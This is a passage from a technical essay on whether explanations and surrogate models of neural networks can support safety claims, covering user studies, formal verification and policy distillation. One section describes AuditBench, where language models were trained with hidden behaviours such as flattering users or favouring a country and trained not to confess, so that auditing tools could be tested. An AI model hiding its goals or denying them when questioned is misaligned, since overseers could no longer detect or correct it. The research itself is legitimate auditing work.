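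Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a better measure, which deletes the pixels a heatmap rates as most important and records how far the network's confidence drops. They recruited 1,150 people, who studied a network's answers with or without heatmaps and then predicted its answers on new pictures, this time with no heatmaps to help them. The usefulness of a method is the ratio

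$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}}$$

averaged over three rounds of training. In a version of the wolf and husky task, Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, reached 1.34, with participants predicting about 82% of answers instead of 62%. For telling two plant families apart by their leaves, the best methods reached 1.13. None of the six methods helped people predict when a network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes.

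Faithfulness didn't explain these differences. Where heatmaps did help, the least useful methods were among the most faithful. This suggests that faithfulness might even be harmful, but the evidence is tentative because there were only six methods per task. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the network uses but not what it detects there. Knowing that the network uses the ears is little help when both foxes have similar ears.

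These methods also differ in how complex their heatmaps are and how they look, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. To do that, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, generated curves that each contained a peak or a valley hidden among random fluctuations. A simulated AI classified the curves by this feature, and a heatmap showed 200 participants where it was. Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmap sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region, and changed nothing else. After 20 practice curves, participants predicted the AI's answers on 20 more:

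| Heatmap's overlap with the right region | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so correctness does matter when nothing else varies, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of the earlier correlations. The effect seems to have a threshold somewhere above 70% correctness, but the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers. A low faithfulness score may therefore be a good reason to reject an explanation, but a high score is weak evidence that it will help. The analogy with real scores is imperfect because Baer and colleagues knew the right region exactly, whereas a real metric has to estimate it.

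People's opinions of explanations are not enough to show whether the explanations help with a task. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 explanations of the form "the answer would change if these features changed". Of seven computed scores, only one correlated significantly with the ratings overall, at 0.31. People preferred explanations that changed few features of a mushroom, but for obesity they tended to prefer fuller ones. The scores were therefore poor predictors of approval, and approval can differ from usefulness. In the 2025 study *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, explanations that users could act on improved their performance but made no significant difference to the survey ratings. The fraud analysts, by contrast, gained confidence without making better decisions.

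### Cost, luck and the shortage of failures

Task tests needn't be expensive. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one heatmap method on one task at about $50. That price is for lay people who spend a few minutes online, but experts are scarcer, as the fraud experiment shows. Simulating users first can reduce the number of methods that experts have to try. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models as the simulated users, as a preliminary to studies with people.

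Simulated users are themselves surrogates and can also mislead. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones from four countries in tests of retail assistants. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the assistants' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were least realistic as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

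The complaint that task tests are narrow is harder to answer. The reversal between LIME and SHAP means that a good result on one question can't justify using the same explanation for another, so each new use needs a new test. Fidelity's bound on error rates still holds when the definition of an error changes, but it only helps with questions about error rates.

A surrogate can also pass because its users are lucky or skilled. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, people beat the classifier working alone by 4 percentage points on everyday photographs when they saw only its label and confidence. Heatmaps raised the gain to as much as 8 points, but one of the three kinds of heatmap simply marked the most prominent object and took no account of the classifier. The usual remedy is to subtract what users can do without help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines the difference for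 predictions of a model's behaviour:

$$\text{simulatability gain} = \text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

Some studies, including *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), test people before and after they see explanations. Colin and colleagues object that people may improve between the two rounds through practice alone, so they gave each participant only one condition. Placebo explanations also help, because they show whether any explanation would have had the same effect. Even with these controls, users may succeed without understanding the network. Of the 23 participants who did well with Baer and colleagues' perfect heatmaps, 11 couldn't name the right rule, though some may have struggled to put it into words.

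The most serious objection is that there may be no examples of rare and catastrophic failures to test on. Even a perfect record is weak evidence if the test is small. To be 95% confident that a surrogate misses fewer than 1% of the kind of failure at issue, an engineer would need to see it catch about 300 randomly drawn examples without a miss.

One reply is to create the failures on purpose. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the tested model to continue,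 raised this to 58%. Sparse autoencoders, which replicate a model's internal activations, helped little.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools revealed good evidence when tested on their own but didn't help the agent. The agent used them too little, couldn't pick out the signal, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. This supports testing on the task, since testing the tools without the agent would have missed these problems.

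Planted failures may still differ from natural ones. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, so a tool's success depends partly on how the experimenters planted the behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

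Karvonen and colleagues collected many such edits and asked an AI agent to predict which ones changed the behaviour. They gave the agent sparse autoencoders and two other tools for reading activations, all of which had helped to find planted behaviours in earlier studies. None of the three improved its predictions. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. They may do better at other tasks, and anyone with access to the model could run an edit instead of predicting its effect. But their success with planted behaviours was not enough to predict how well they would work on natural ones, and there is no natural case to test them on for a catastrophic failure that has never happened.

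## The view that safety claims need a proven link to the network

A proof can rule out a failure that has never happened, because it covers every input in a stated range. Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of hardware and software mathematically, therefore want more from a surrogate than good test results. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that a test checks a single input, whereas a safety claim covers every permitted input. Fidelity scores have the same limit as tests, since a surrogate that matches its network on a million inputs may still differ from it on others.

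For a network $f$, a set of permitted inputs $X$ and a safety property $\psi$, the claim is

$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x))$$

A program called a verifier searches $X$ for an input that violates the property. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the claim. Otherwise it returns the violating input, called a counterexample.

A proof about a surrogate is useful only if it carries over to the network. In *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) argue that verifying a distilled or pruned network guarantees nothing about the original, because there is no formal link between the two. Some researchers have verified decision trees that imitate networks, even without such a link, but on the strict view the surrogate's construction must guarantee one.

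An over-approximation has a very simple link. Its output $\bar N(x)$ is at least as high as the network's output $N(x)$ on every input, so any upper limit $c$ on the first is also a limit on the second:

$$N(x) \le \bar N(x) \le c$$

### Merging neurons and splitting them again

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, build over-approximations by merging neurons. Each hidden neuron in their networks adds up its inputs, multiplied by its incoming weights, and applies the function ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The neuron's outgoing weights then determine how much it contributes to each neuron in the next layer. The method has five steps:

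1. Sort the hidden neurons by the sign of their outgoing weights and by whether raising their value raises or lowers the final output. Replace a neuron that has mixed effects with up to four copies, one of each kind, which together do the same job.
2. Merge neurons of the same kind within a layer. If raising their values raises the output, give the merged neuron the largest of their incoming weights on each connection. If it lowers the output, use the smallest. Either way, add up their outgoing weights.
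3. Try to prove the upper limit on the merged network. If the proof succeeds, the limit holds for the original.
4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, run the original network on it. If the original also exceeds the limit, the property is false.
5. If the original stays within the limit, the counterexample is spurious, meaning that the merging created it. Split a merged neuron and go back to step 3.

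Step 2 works because the values arriving at a merged neuron are outputs of other ReLUs, so they are never negative, and larger incoming weights can only increase the weighted sum. If the verifier always finishes, the process must end, because enough splits restore the original network.

Elboher and colleagues multiply how much merging changed each neuron's incoming weights by how much it changed the neuron's value on the counterexample, then separate the neuron with the largest product. In one example, three neurons would have the values 1, 4 and 2 on their own, but the merged neuron has the value 4. Their products are 9, 0 and 4, so the first neuron is separated and the other two stay merged.

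### A valid proof from a poor imitation

Suppose the original network is $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(2x)$, for $x$ from 0 to 1. Neither ReLU receives a negative input, so $y = 3x$. The two neurons have incoming weights of 1 and 2, and both have an outgoing weight of 1. The merged neuron has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1 + 1 = 2, which gives $2 \times \text{ReLU}(2x) = 4x$.

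| Limit to prove | Merged network | Original at the counterexample | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $y$ at most 5 | Never exceeds 4 | No counterexample | The limit holds for the original |
| $y$ at most 3.5 | Reaches 4 at $x = 1$ | 3, within the limit | Spurious, so split the neuron |
| $y$ at most 2.5 | Reaches 4 at $x = 1$ | 3, over the limit | The original breaks the limit |

In the second case, splitting the neuron restores the original network. Its output never exceeds 3, so the second attempt at the proof succeeds.

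The merged network imitates the original poorly by the usual measures, with an average error of 0.5 and an R-squared of 0.56. A surrogate that computed $2.9x$ would have an average error of only 0.05 and an R-squared above 0.99. But a verifier could prove that this surrogate never exceeds 2.95, while the original reaches 3, so the more faithful surrogate can support a false safety claim. Any upper limit proved on the merged network also holds for the original. A crude over-approximation can still waste time, since it may need many splits before a proof succeeds.

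Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 hidden neurons. They gave the same verifier up to 20 hours per query, with and without merging:

| Properties | Queries | Solved with merging | Solved without | Median time with merging | Median time without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
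| Two specific to collision avoidance | 90 | 58 | 35 | 1,045 s | 63,671 s |
| Same advice after small input changes | 900 | 805 | 893 | 0.026 s | 15.07 s |

The times cover only the queries that both versions solved. Merging made these much faster to solve, but it left 88 more of the robustness queries unsolved. In the first row, the copies made in step 1 made the merged networks that settled the queries larger on average than the originals, with 385 neurons instead of 310 (counting inputs and outputs), but they were still easier to verify.

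The fidelity of the first merged network mattered less than the researchers expected. In one version, they stopped merging as soon as the property failed on any sample input. In the other, they merged everything they could, leaving at most four neurons in each hidden layer. The second version was almost always faster, even though it started from a much cruder network.

Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted the idea to a common type of image network. They cut the connections into selected neurons and let each of those neurons take any value within its proved range. In their toy example, the original network's output is always 0, but the simplified network's output can reach 2. The simplified network can therefore be used to prove that the original's output stays below 5, but trying to prove that it stays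 below 1 produces a spurious counterexample. On real queries, the method reduced running time by a modest 15.7% on average.

Chau and colleagues object that a surrogate built with Elboher's method works for only one property. The method requires a network with a single output, so an engineer has to build any more complicated property into the network before merging neurons.

### Smaller networks with an error bound

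A surrogate would be more reusable if it came with a limit on how far its output can be above or below the network's. If the limit is 0.2 and the surrogate's output never exceeds 3, the network's output never exceeds 3.2.

Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, build such surrogates by merging neurons that behave alike. They run the network on sample inputs, record every neuron's values, and group neurons with similar records. One neuron from each group stays and takes over the outgoing weights of the rest. If $\varepsilon_{\ell+1}$ is the gap between the neurons of layer $\ell+1$ and the ones that represent them, the error grows from layer to layer by at most

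$$|\text{err}_{\ell+1}| \le |W_\ell\, \text{err}_\ell| + \varepsilon_{\ell+1}$$

where $W_\ell$ contains the weights between the layers. Each layer passes on the errors of the previous one, multiplied by its weights, and adds its own.

They used a network with six hidden layers of 300 neurons that classifies handwritten digits. For 197 of 200 images, an existing verifier could prove in 48 minutes that small changes to the pixels would not alter the answer. Ashok and colleagues then verified smaller versions and tried to transfer the proofs to the original:

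| Neurons removed | Proofs transferred to the original | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14.7% | 195 of 200 | 36 min |
| 15.3% | 190 of 200 | 36 min |
| 18.1% | 63 of 200 | 35 min |
| 19.4% | 0 of 200 | 34 min |

In the last row, the verifier still proved the smaller surrogate network robust on 196 images. The surrogate was about as robust as the original, but its error bound had become too loose for any of the proofs to apply to the original. An engineer could not have detected this from accuracy, because the same kind of merging could remove 39.9% of this network's neurons and reduce its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Deploying the surrogate instead of the original would avoid the problem, because the proofs would no longer need a link to the original.

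The argument for the transferred proofs is also incomplete, because Ashok and colleagues measure $\varepsilon$ on the sample images but use it for proofs about every slightly altered version of an image. Suppose the only sample is $x = 1$, and the network adds the outputs of two neurons, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(3x - 2)$. Both neurons output 1 on the sample, so the measured difference is zero and the merged network computes $2 \times \text{ReLU}(x)$. At $x = 1.5$ the merged network gives 3, but the original gives 1.5 + 2.5 = 4. The transferred proofs are therefore sound only if the differences between merged neurons stay as small on the altered images as on the samples.

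Chau and colleagues call this kind of merging semantic because it depends on how neurons behave on sample inputs. Syntactic merging groups neurons with similar incoming weights, and its guarantees can cover any input. Semantic merging preserves accuracy much better. On digit-recognition networks with at least 400 neurons per layer, their semantic method could remove 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, compared with 55% for a syntactic method.

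Their method replaces each removed neuron with a weighted combination of several others. They prove that the output error of a network with $L$ layers is at most

$$b\,\frac{1 - a^{L-1}}{1 - a}, \qquad a = \lambda(\|W\| + \eta), \quad b = \lambda \|W\| \varepsilon$$

Here $\|W\|$ measures the largest weights, $\eta$ measures how much the replacements change them, $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between a neuron and its replacement, and $\lambda$ is 1 for ReLU. The bound applies only to inputs on which no gap exceeds $\varepsilon$. With $\|W\| = 2$, $\eta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.26 for four layers and 21.9 for eight, so the guarantee can be useless even when each neuron's gap is tiny.

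Measured errors were far smaller. Chau and colleagues compared each replaced neuron's error on new images with its largest error on the images used to build the surrogate. The typical ratio was close to zero, though some neurons had errors on new images that exceeded the earlier maximum. They hope future theory can make use of these small errors, but for now a verifier can't rely on them any more than on a fidelity score.

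Later methods do not rely on samples. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons that have similar bounds over the whole input set, using a rule that guarantees the original network's outputs lie within the merged network's range. The paper combines this with proofs that another program can check. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses merged networks to find provable explanations, which are sets of input features that guarantee the network's answer however the other features vary within a given range. Any such guarantee that holds for the merged network also holds for the original.

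An engineer can also build a surrogate by any method and prove its fidelity afterwards. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The surrogate is a set of linear models, each covering a different region of inputs, and the verifier has to prove that the network's output stays within a fixed margin of each model's output throughout that model's region. The engineer can then use the simple linear models in further proofs.

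### Error margins from sampling

These methods need the network's weights, so outsiders can't use them on closed models. They are also hard to apply to systems that combine networks with other software. Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, settle for a link that holds with a stated probability. They trained a small network to predict how close a simulated self-driving car would come to other road users, given settings such as the weather and the speed of the car in front.

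They compare the prediction with the simulator's result on $K$ random settings and take the largest error as the margin $\lambda$. If

$$K \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + 1\right)$$

then with confidence $1 - \eta$, the error exceeds $\lambda$ on at most a share $\epsilon$ of settings. They chose 1% for $\epsilon$ and 0.1% for $\eta$, for which the formula requires 1,582 runs. A verifier then tries to prove that the predicted distance minus $\lambda$ is at least 10 cm for every setting. If it succeeds, there is 99.9% confidence that the real distance is at least 10 cm in at least 99% of settings.

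The proof succeeded in three of ten cases. Even then, the car might come too close in one setting out of a hundred, which is a weak guarantee for a car. Ordinary testing could justify the same claim more easily, since 688 random runs without a violation would be enough and no surrogate would be needed. The surrogate is more useful for finding which settings are dangerous. Li and colleagues divided the settings into a grid and calculated how far below the safe distance the prediction could fall in each cell, although these calculations leave out the error margin.

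One of the three successful proofs also depended on discarding a run. In one of 3,000 runs of a scenario where the car follows a pedestrian, the car stopped in the middle of the road for no reason. Li and colleagues removed that run and retrained the surrogate, which reduced the margin from 13.4 to 0.7. One run in 3,000 makes little difference to a 99% guarantee, and stopping did not bring the car too close to the pedestrian. But the large margin had revealed a real fault, which the final result does not take into account.

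### How far proofs reached by 2026

Many current verifiers keep the whole network and calculate bounds on its values layer by layer. These bounds can also be loose. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and the next layer computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Both lie between −2 and 2, so a method that treats them separately gives bounds of −4 and 4 for $y_1 + y_2$. But the sum is $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. Such errors accumulate with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this crude method for parts of two digit-recognition networks, the final bounds were too loose by up to 5.6 for the shallower network and 792 for the deeper one. They were still valid, but bounds that loose would rarely prove anything useful.

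More exact methods calculate separate, tighter bounds for the on and off states of a ReLU, which multiplies the number of cases again. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Memory is also a constraint. The weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 GB before the verifier calculates any bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin halved the peak memory on each processor by splitting the work between two, but this caused the loose bounds in deeper networks.

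The annual verification competition gives an idea of the scale researchers can attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. Its largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of Llama-7b. The problem set for that network dates from 2022, and some problems allow only one pixel to change.

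The competition's 2026 set of image transformers contains two small versions of the type of network behind language models, each with about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers. The set's organisers shrank the networks to make verification feasible, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The verifiers had 100 seconds to prove that changing the pixel values by up to 1/255 would not change a network's answer. Nobody in the competition tried to prove anything about a network close to the size of a current language model.

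A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but earlier rules accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rule in 2026 but note that rounding can still change the verdict on borderline cases. An AI wrote most of that year's second-place tool over two months. This makes checkable proofs more attractive, because an engineer can trust the result without trusting the program that found it.

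Finally, someone has to write down the safety property. Elboher and colleagues note that human experts had to formulate the collision-avoidance properties, whereas robustness to small changes is easy to formulate and desirable for any network. This helps to explain why researchers have studied robustness so much, but even a perfectly robust network can give the wrong answer. In 2026 the competition adopted a richer property language that can refer to several networks at once. An engineer could use it to state that a surrogate and its network never differ by more than a given amount.

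Harm is much harder to express in such a language. The competition's sentence classifier has about 4,000 parameters and takes 30 numbers as input. A verifier can prove that the classifier's answer stays the same throughout a region around those numbers, but it can't determine whether the region contains every rewording an attacker might try, or whether the answer is right for all of them.

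## Does high average agreement carry a safety property over?

High fidelity alone rarely justifies assuming that a safety property verified on a surrogate also holds for the network. Engineers often can't build a surrogate with a proven link to their network, so they may be tempted to verify one that agrees with it on nearly every decision instead. But the few disagreements may occur in dangerous situations. A fidelity score also measures agreement on single decisions, whereas a drone or a car makes hundreds in a row, any one of which may cause an accident.

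### What fidelity guarantees in the worst case

Suppose the surrogate and the network disagree on a share $e$ of inputs, and a share $q$ of inputs are dangerous. In the worst case, as many disagreements as possible fall on dangerous inputs, so

$$P(\text{disagree} \mid \text{dangerous}) = \frac{P(\text{disagree and dangerous})}{P(\text{dangerous})} \le \frac{e}{q}$$

A surrogate with 97.9% fidelity disagrees with the network on a fraction $e$ = 2.1% of inputs. If a fraction $q$ = 1% of inputs are dangerous, the surrogate could disagree with the network on all of them, because $e$ is larger than $q$. To guarantee 95% agreement on the dangerous inputs, $e/q$ must be at most 0.05, so $e$ must be at most 0.05% and fidelity at least 99.95%.

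| Share of inputs that are dangerous | Agreement on them guaranteed by 97.9% fidelity | Fidelity needed to guarantee 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 79% | 99.5% |
| 1% | None | 99.95% |
| 0.1% | None | 99.995% |

The surrogate that let through the only malware message in 100 was an example of this worst case, with $e$ and $q$ both 1%. Most surrogates will do better. If the disagreements were spread evenly across inputs, 97.9% fidelity overall would mean 97.9% fidelity on dangerous inputs too, but someone has to check that the spread is even.

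A second calculation covers decisions made in a row. Start the network and the surrogate in the same state and expose both to the same chance events, such as gusts of wind. As long as they choose the same actions, the two runs are identical. If they agree on all $H$ decisions, a collision happens in both runs or in neither. The probability of a collision can therefore differ by no more than the probability of at least one disagreement:

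$$|p_f - p_g| \le P(\text{at least one disagreement}) \le e_1 + \dots + e_H = He$$

Here $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the collision probabilities for the network and the surrogate, $e_t$ is the probability that they disagree at decision $t$, and $e$ is the average of $e_t$ over all decisions. $e$ must be measured on runs controlled by one of the two models. Either model works, because both visit the same states up to their first disagreement.

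If a surrogate and its network disagree on one decision in a thousand, their collision probabilities can differ by up to 1 percentage point over ten decisions and up to 20 points over 200. The real difference is usually smaller, but it can come close to these limits. On a narrow path where any wrong move causes a crash, a surrogate with this error rate would crash in $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or 18%, of the runs that the network completes safely.

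Losses that build up over a run can grow faster than the run's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a copy that never recovers from its first mistake and loses a point for every remaining step. With one mistake per thousand decisions, it would lose about 19 points on average in a run of 200 steps and about 70 in a run of 400, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

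### VIPER and the decisions that matter

Researchers who train one controller to copy another have long known about this problem. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a simple program trained to steer a racing kart by copying a human player. The program kept falling off the track, which floats in space. More laps from the human didn't help, because the laps were all similar and never showed how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, another copy got stuck against obstacles because its expert always jumped well before reaching them.

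Their remedy, DAgger, lets the copy take control and records the states it reaches. The expert then labels each state with the action it would have taken there, and the copy trains on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track. Ross and colleagues also show that the extra loss over $T$ steps is at most $uTe$, where $e$ is now the error rate on states the copy itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. $u$ is small if the expert can always recover quickly, but if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

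Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added weights to this method. Their algorithm, VIPER, copies a network into a decision tree in these steps:

1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it chooses.
2. Draw a training sample from these records, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
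4. Run the tree, label the states it visits with the network's actions, and add them to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that does best in a final test.

The weight of a state $s$ is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the reward the network can expect from that state onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is what it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. In a game of Pong, the weight should be small while the ball is moving away and large when it is about to pass the paddle.

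Bastani and colleagues use a simple maze to show how much the weights in the score can matter. A corridor has a large prize at each end, and the left one is worth slightly more. To collect the left prize, a player has to walk left almost to the end and then turn down a side passage. The network does this perfectly. A copy that always walks left agrees with the network at every step except the turn but wins nothing, while a copy that always walks right disagrees at almost every step but wins nearly as much as the network. Plain fidelity is far higher for the first copy, but the weighted score is higher for the second.

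The weights also make trees smaller. On Atari Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger's needed 7,967. Checking whether small changes to a game state would alter the tree's action took under 3 seconds per state for VIPER's tree and about 40 seconds for DAgger's.

A decision tree extracted from a network can match it in tests and still differ from it on a safety property. On a simplified Pong game, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games, as the network had. A verifier then found that the tree could lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The network didn't lose from that position, though it may have had other weaknesses that nobody found. The researchers added one rule to the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses. This proof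 didn't have to hold for the network, because they meant the tree to replace it.

For anyone who plans to deploy the tree, fidelity matters only if it helps the tree perform well. *SPOT* (2025) argues that the best small tree may behave differently from the best network, so copying the network can be counterproductive.

Good average performance is also weak evidence that the tree itself is safe. Bastani and colleagues had proved that their tree could keep a pole balanced on a moving cart for ten steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) checked six trees on a version of this task over 200 steps, three made with VIPER and three trained directly. All six had near-perfect average scores, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for the full 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. The method can raise false alarms, but the researchers found actual failures in two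 of the VIPER trees. One of these failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting positions, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of including such a start.

### A verified drone swarm

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) verified decision trees distilled from neural networks, but wanted the results to hold for the networks. The networks control simulated drones searching a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. At each of up to 200 steps, a drone stays still or moves one cell and sends one of 128 possible messages to nearby drones.

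They described each situation with 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received, and then fitted a decision tree to 100,000 of the network's decisions. With five drones, the trees matched the network on 97.9% of held-out decisions, compared with 78.2% for trees that used only the drones' raw observations.

They translated the trees into a Markov chain, which lists every possible state and the chance of moving from each to the next. They then used PRISM, a program for analysing such models, to calculate how likely each event was. A joint model of all five drones would have been too large, so they modelled two at a time, approximated the others with statistics from simulated runs, and added up the collision probabilities for all ten pairs. If the figure for each pair is right, the sum can't be lower than the probability of at least one collision.

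They checked 18 properties: five about safety, six about making progress and seven about cooperation. The trees satisfied 16, including all five safety properties:

| Safety property | Required | Calculated from the trees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% |
| A drone breaches the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% |
| Drones always keep their distance | At least 95% | 97.2% |
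| The drones reach a deadlock | At most 2% | 0.8% |
| The drones stay in contact | At least 90% | 94.3% |

The trees captured all three targets in 43.8% of runs, below the required 50%, and divided up roles in 68.8%, below the required 75%.

Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated episodes and published a comparison for six of the 18 properties:

| Property | Trees | Networks | Difference in points |
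| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| A drone breaches the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| Drones always keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 |
| Drones capture at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
| Drones capture all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 |
| Drones coordinate a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

The trees and networks have similar safety figures, and no property in the table passes for one and fails for the other. The trees also look slightly less safe than the networks on all six properties, and understating a network's safety is a safer error than overstating it.

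Some of this caution comes from the translation to a Markov chain, which sometimes takes a random action where a tree's prediction is unreliable. When Farooq and Iqbal removed these random actions, the collision figure fell to 0.25%, the boundary figure fell to 1.9% and the distance figure rose to 97.6%, all closer to the networks' own figures. A different set of trees could still make the networks look safer than they are.

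### Testing the argument

Farooq and Iqbal state the worst-case bound $He$ and acknowledge that it is useless for their system. With $H = 200$ and $e = 2.1\%$, the bound allows the collision probabilities to differ by up to 4.2, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A full run contains 4.2 disagreements on average, and if these were independent, about 99% of runs would contain at least one.

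For the bound to keep the networks under the 1% limit, the difference could be at most 0.7 points, since the trees' own collision figure is 0.3%. The required error rate is therefore

$$e \le \frac{0.01 - 0.003}{200} = 0.0035\%$$

which is a fidelity of 99.9965%. Demonstrating such a low error rate with 95% confidence would take about 86,000 randomly drawn decisions without a single disagreement. The study used 20,000 held-out decisions to measure fidelity. Its deepest trees, with about 4,200 internal nodes, reached a fidelity of only 98.3%.

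Even these figures are too optimistic, because the bound is for a single controller. With five drones, the runs can separate as soon as any drone's tree chooses a different action from its network. A run then has up to 1,000 decisions instead of 200, so the bound rises to 21 and the permitted error rate falls to 0.0007%. The bound also covers only the step from network to tree, and does not account for the random actions or the approximated neighbours.

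The study's separate worst-case argument for the neighbours contains an arithmetic mistake. Farooq and Iqbal assume an error of up to 0.08 percentage points for each pair of drones. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the total error could be 1.68 points. Adding this to the calculated collision probability of 0.41% gives 2.09%, yet they conclude that the probability stays "well below the 1% safety threshold". With five drones, the same reasoning gives 0.3% plus 0.8 points, or 1.1%, which is also over the threshold.

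The true error is probably much smaller. The 0.08 points seems to be the change in the collision figure for the whole group when the researchers used half as much data, in which case multiplying it by the number of pairs was unnecessary. But a test like this shows only how sensitive the result is to the amount of data, so it can't rule out a systematic error in how the model represents neighbours.

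Two of the 18 results also seem to contradict each other. One property requires the drones to capture at least three targets in at least 70% of runs, and another requires them to capture all targets within 200 steps in at least 50%. There are only three targets and every run lasts at most 200 steps, so these definitions describe the same event, but the first property passed and the second failed at 43.8%. At least one of the definitions or results must be wrong, though neither property concerns safety.

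The simulations are better evidence, but they have gaps too. All six safety differences are larger than the margins listed beside them, although Farooq and Iqbal describe the differences as within their 95% confidence intervals. For collisions, the difference is 0.1 points and the margin is 0.09. The differences are small but probably real. The published comparison also leaves out two of the five safety properties, deadlock and staying in contact.

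### Where the disagreements fall

The trees' and networks' collision figures are close even though the two disagree several times per run. Farooq and Iqbal found that about 68% of the disagreements occurred in crowded areas, where a drone had at least three others within messaging range, but only 7% occurred within two cells of another drone. They conclude that this is why the safety figures match better than the target-capture figures.

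This is plausible, but the 7% doesn't show that the trees are more reliable near other drones. That depends on how often drones are that close, which the study doesn't report. If they are that close in 7% of all decisions, the disagreement rate there is 2.1%, the same as everywhere else, but if they are that close in only 1% of decisions, the rate is nearly 15%.

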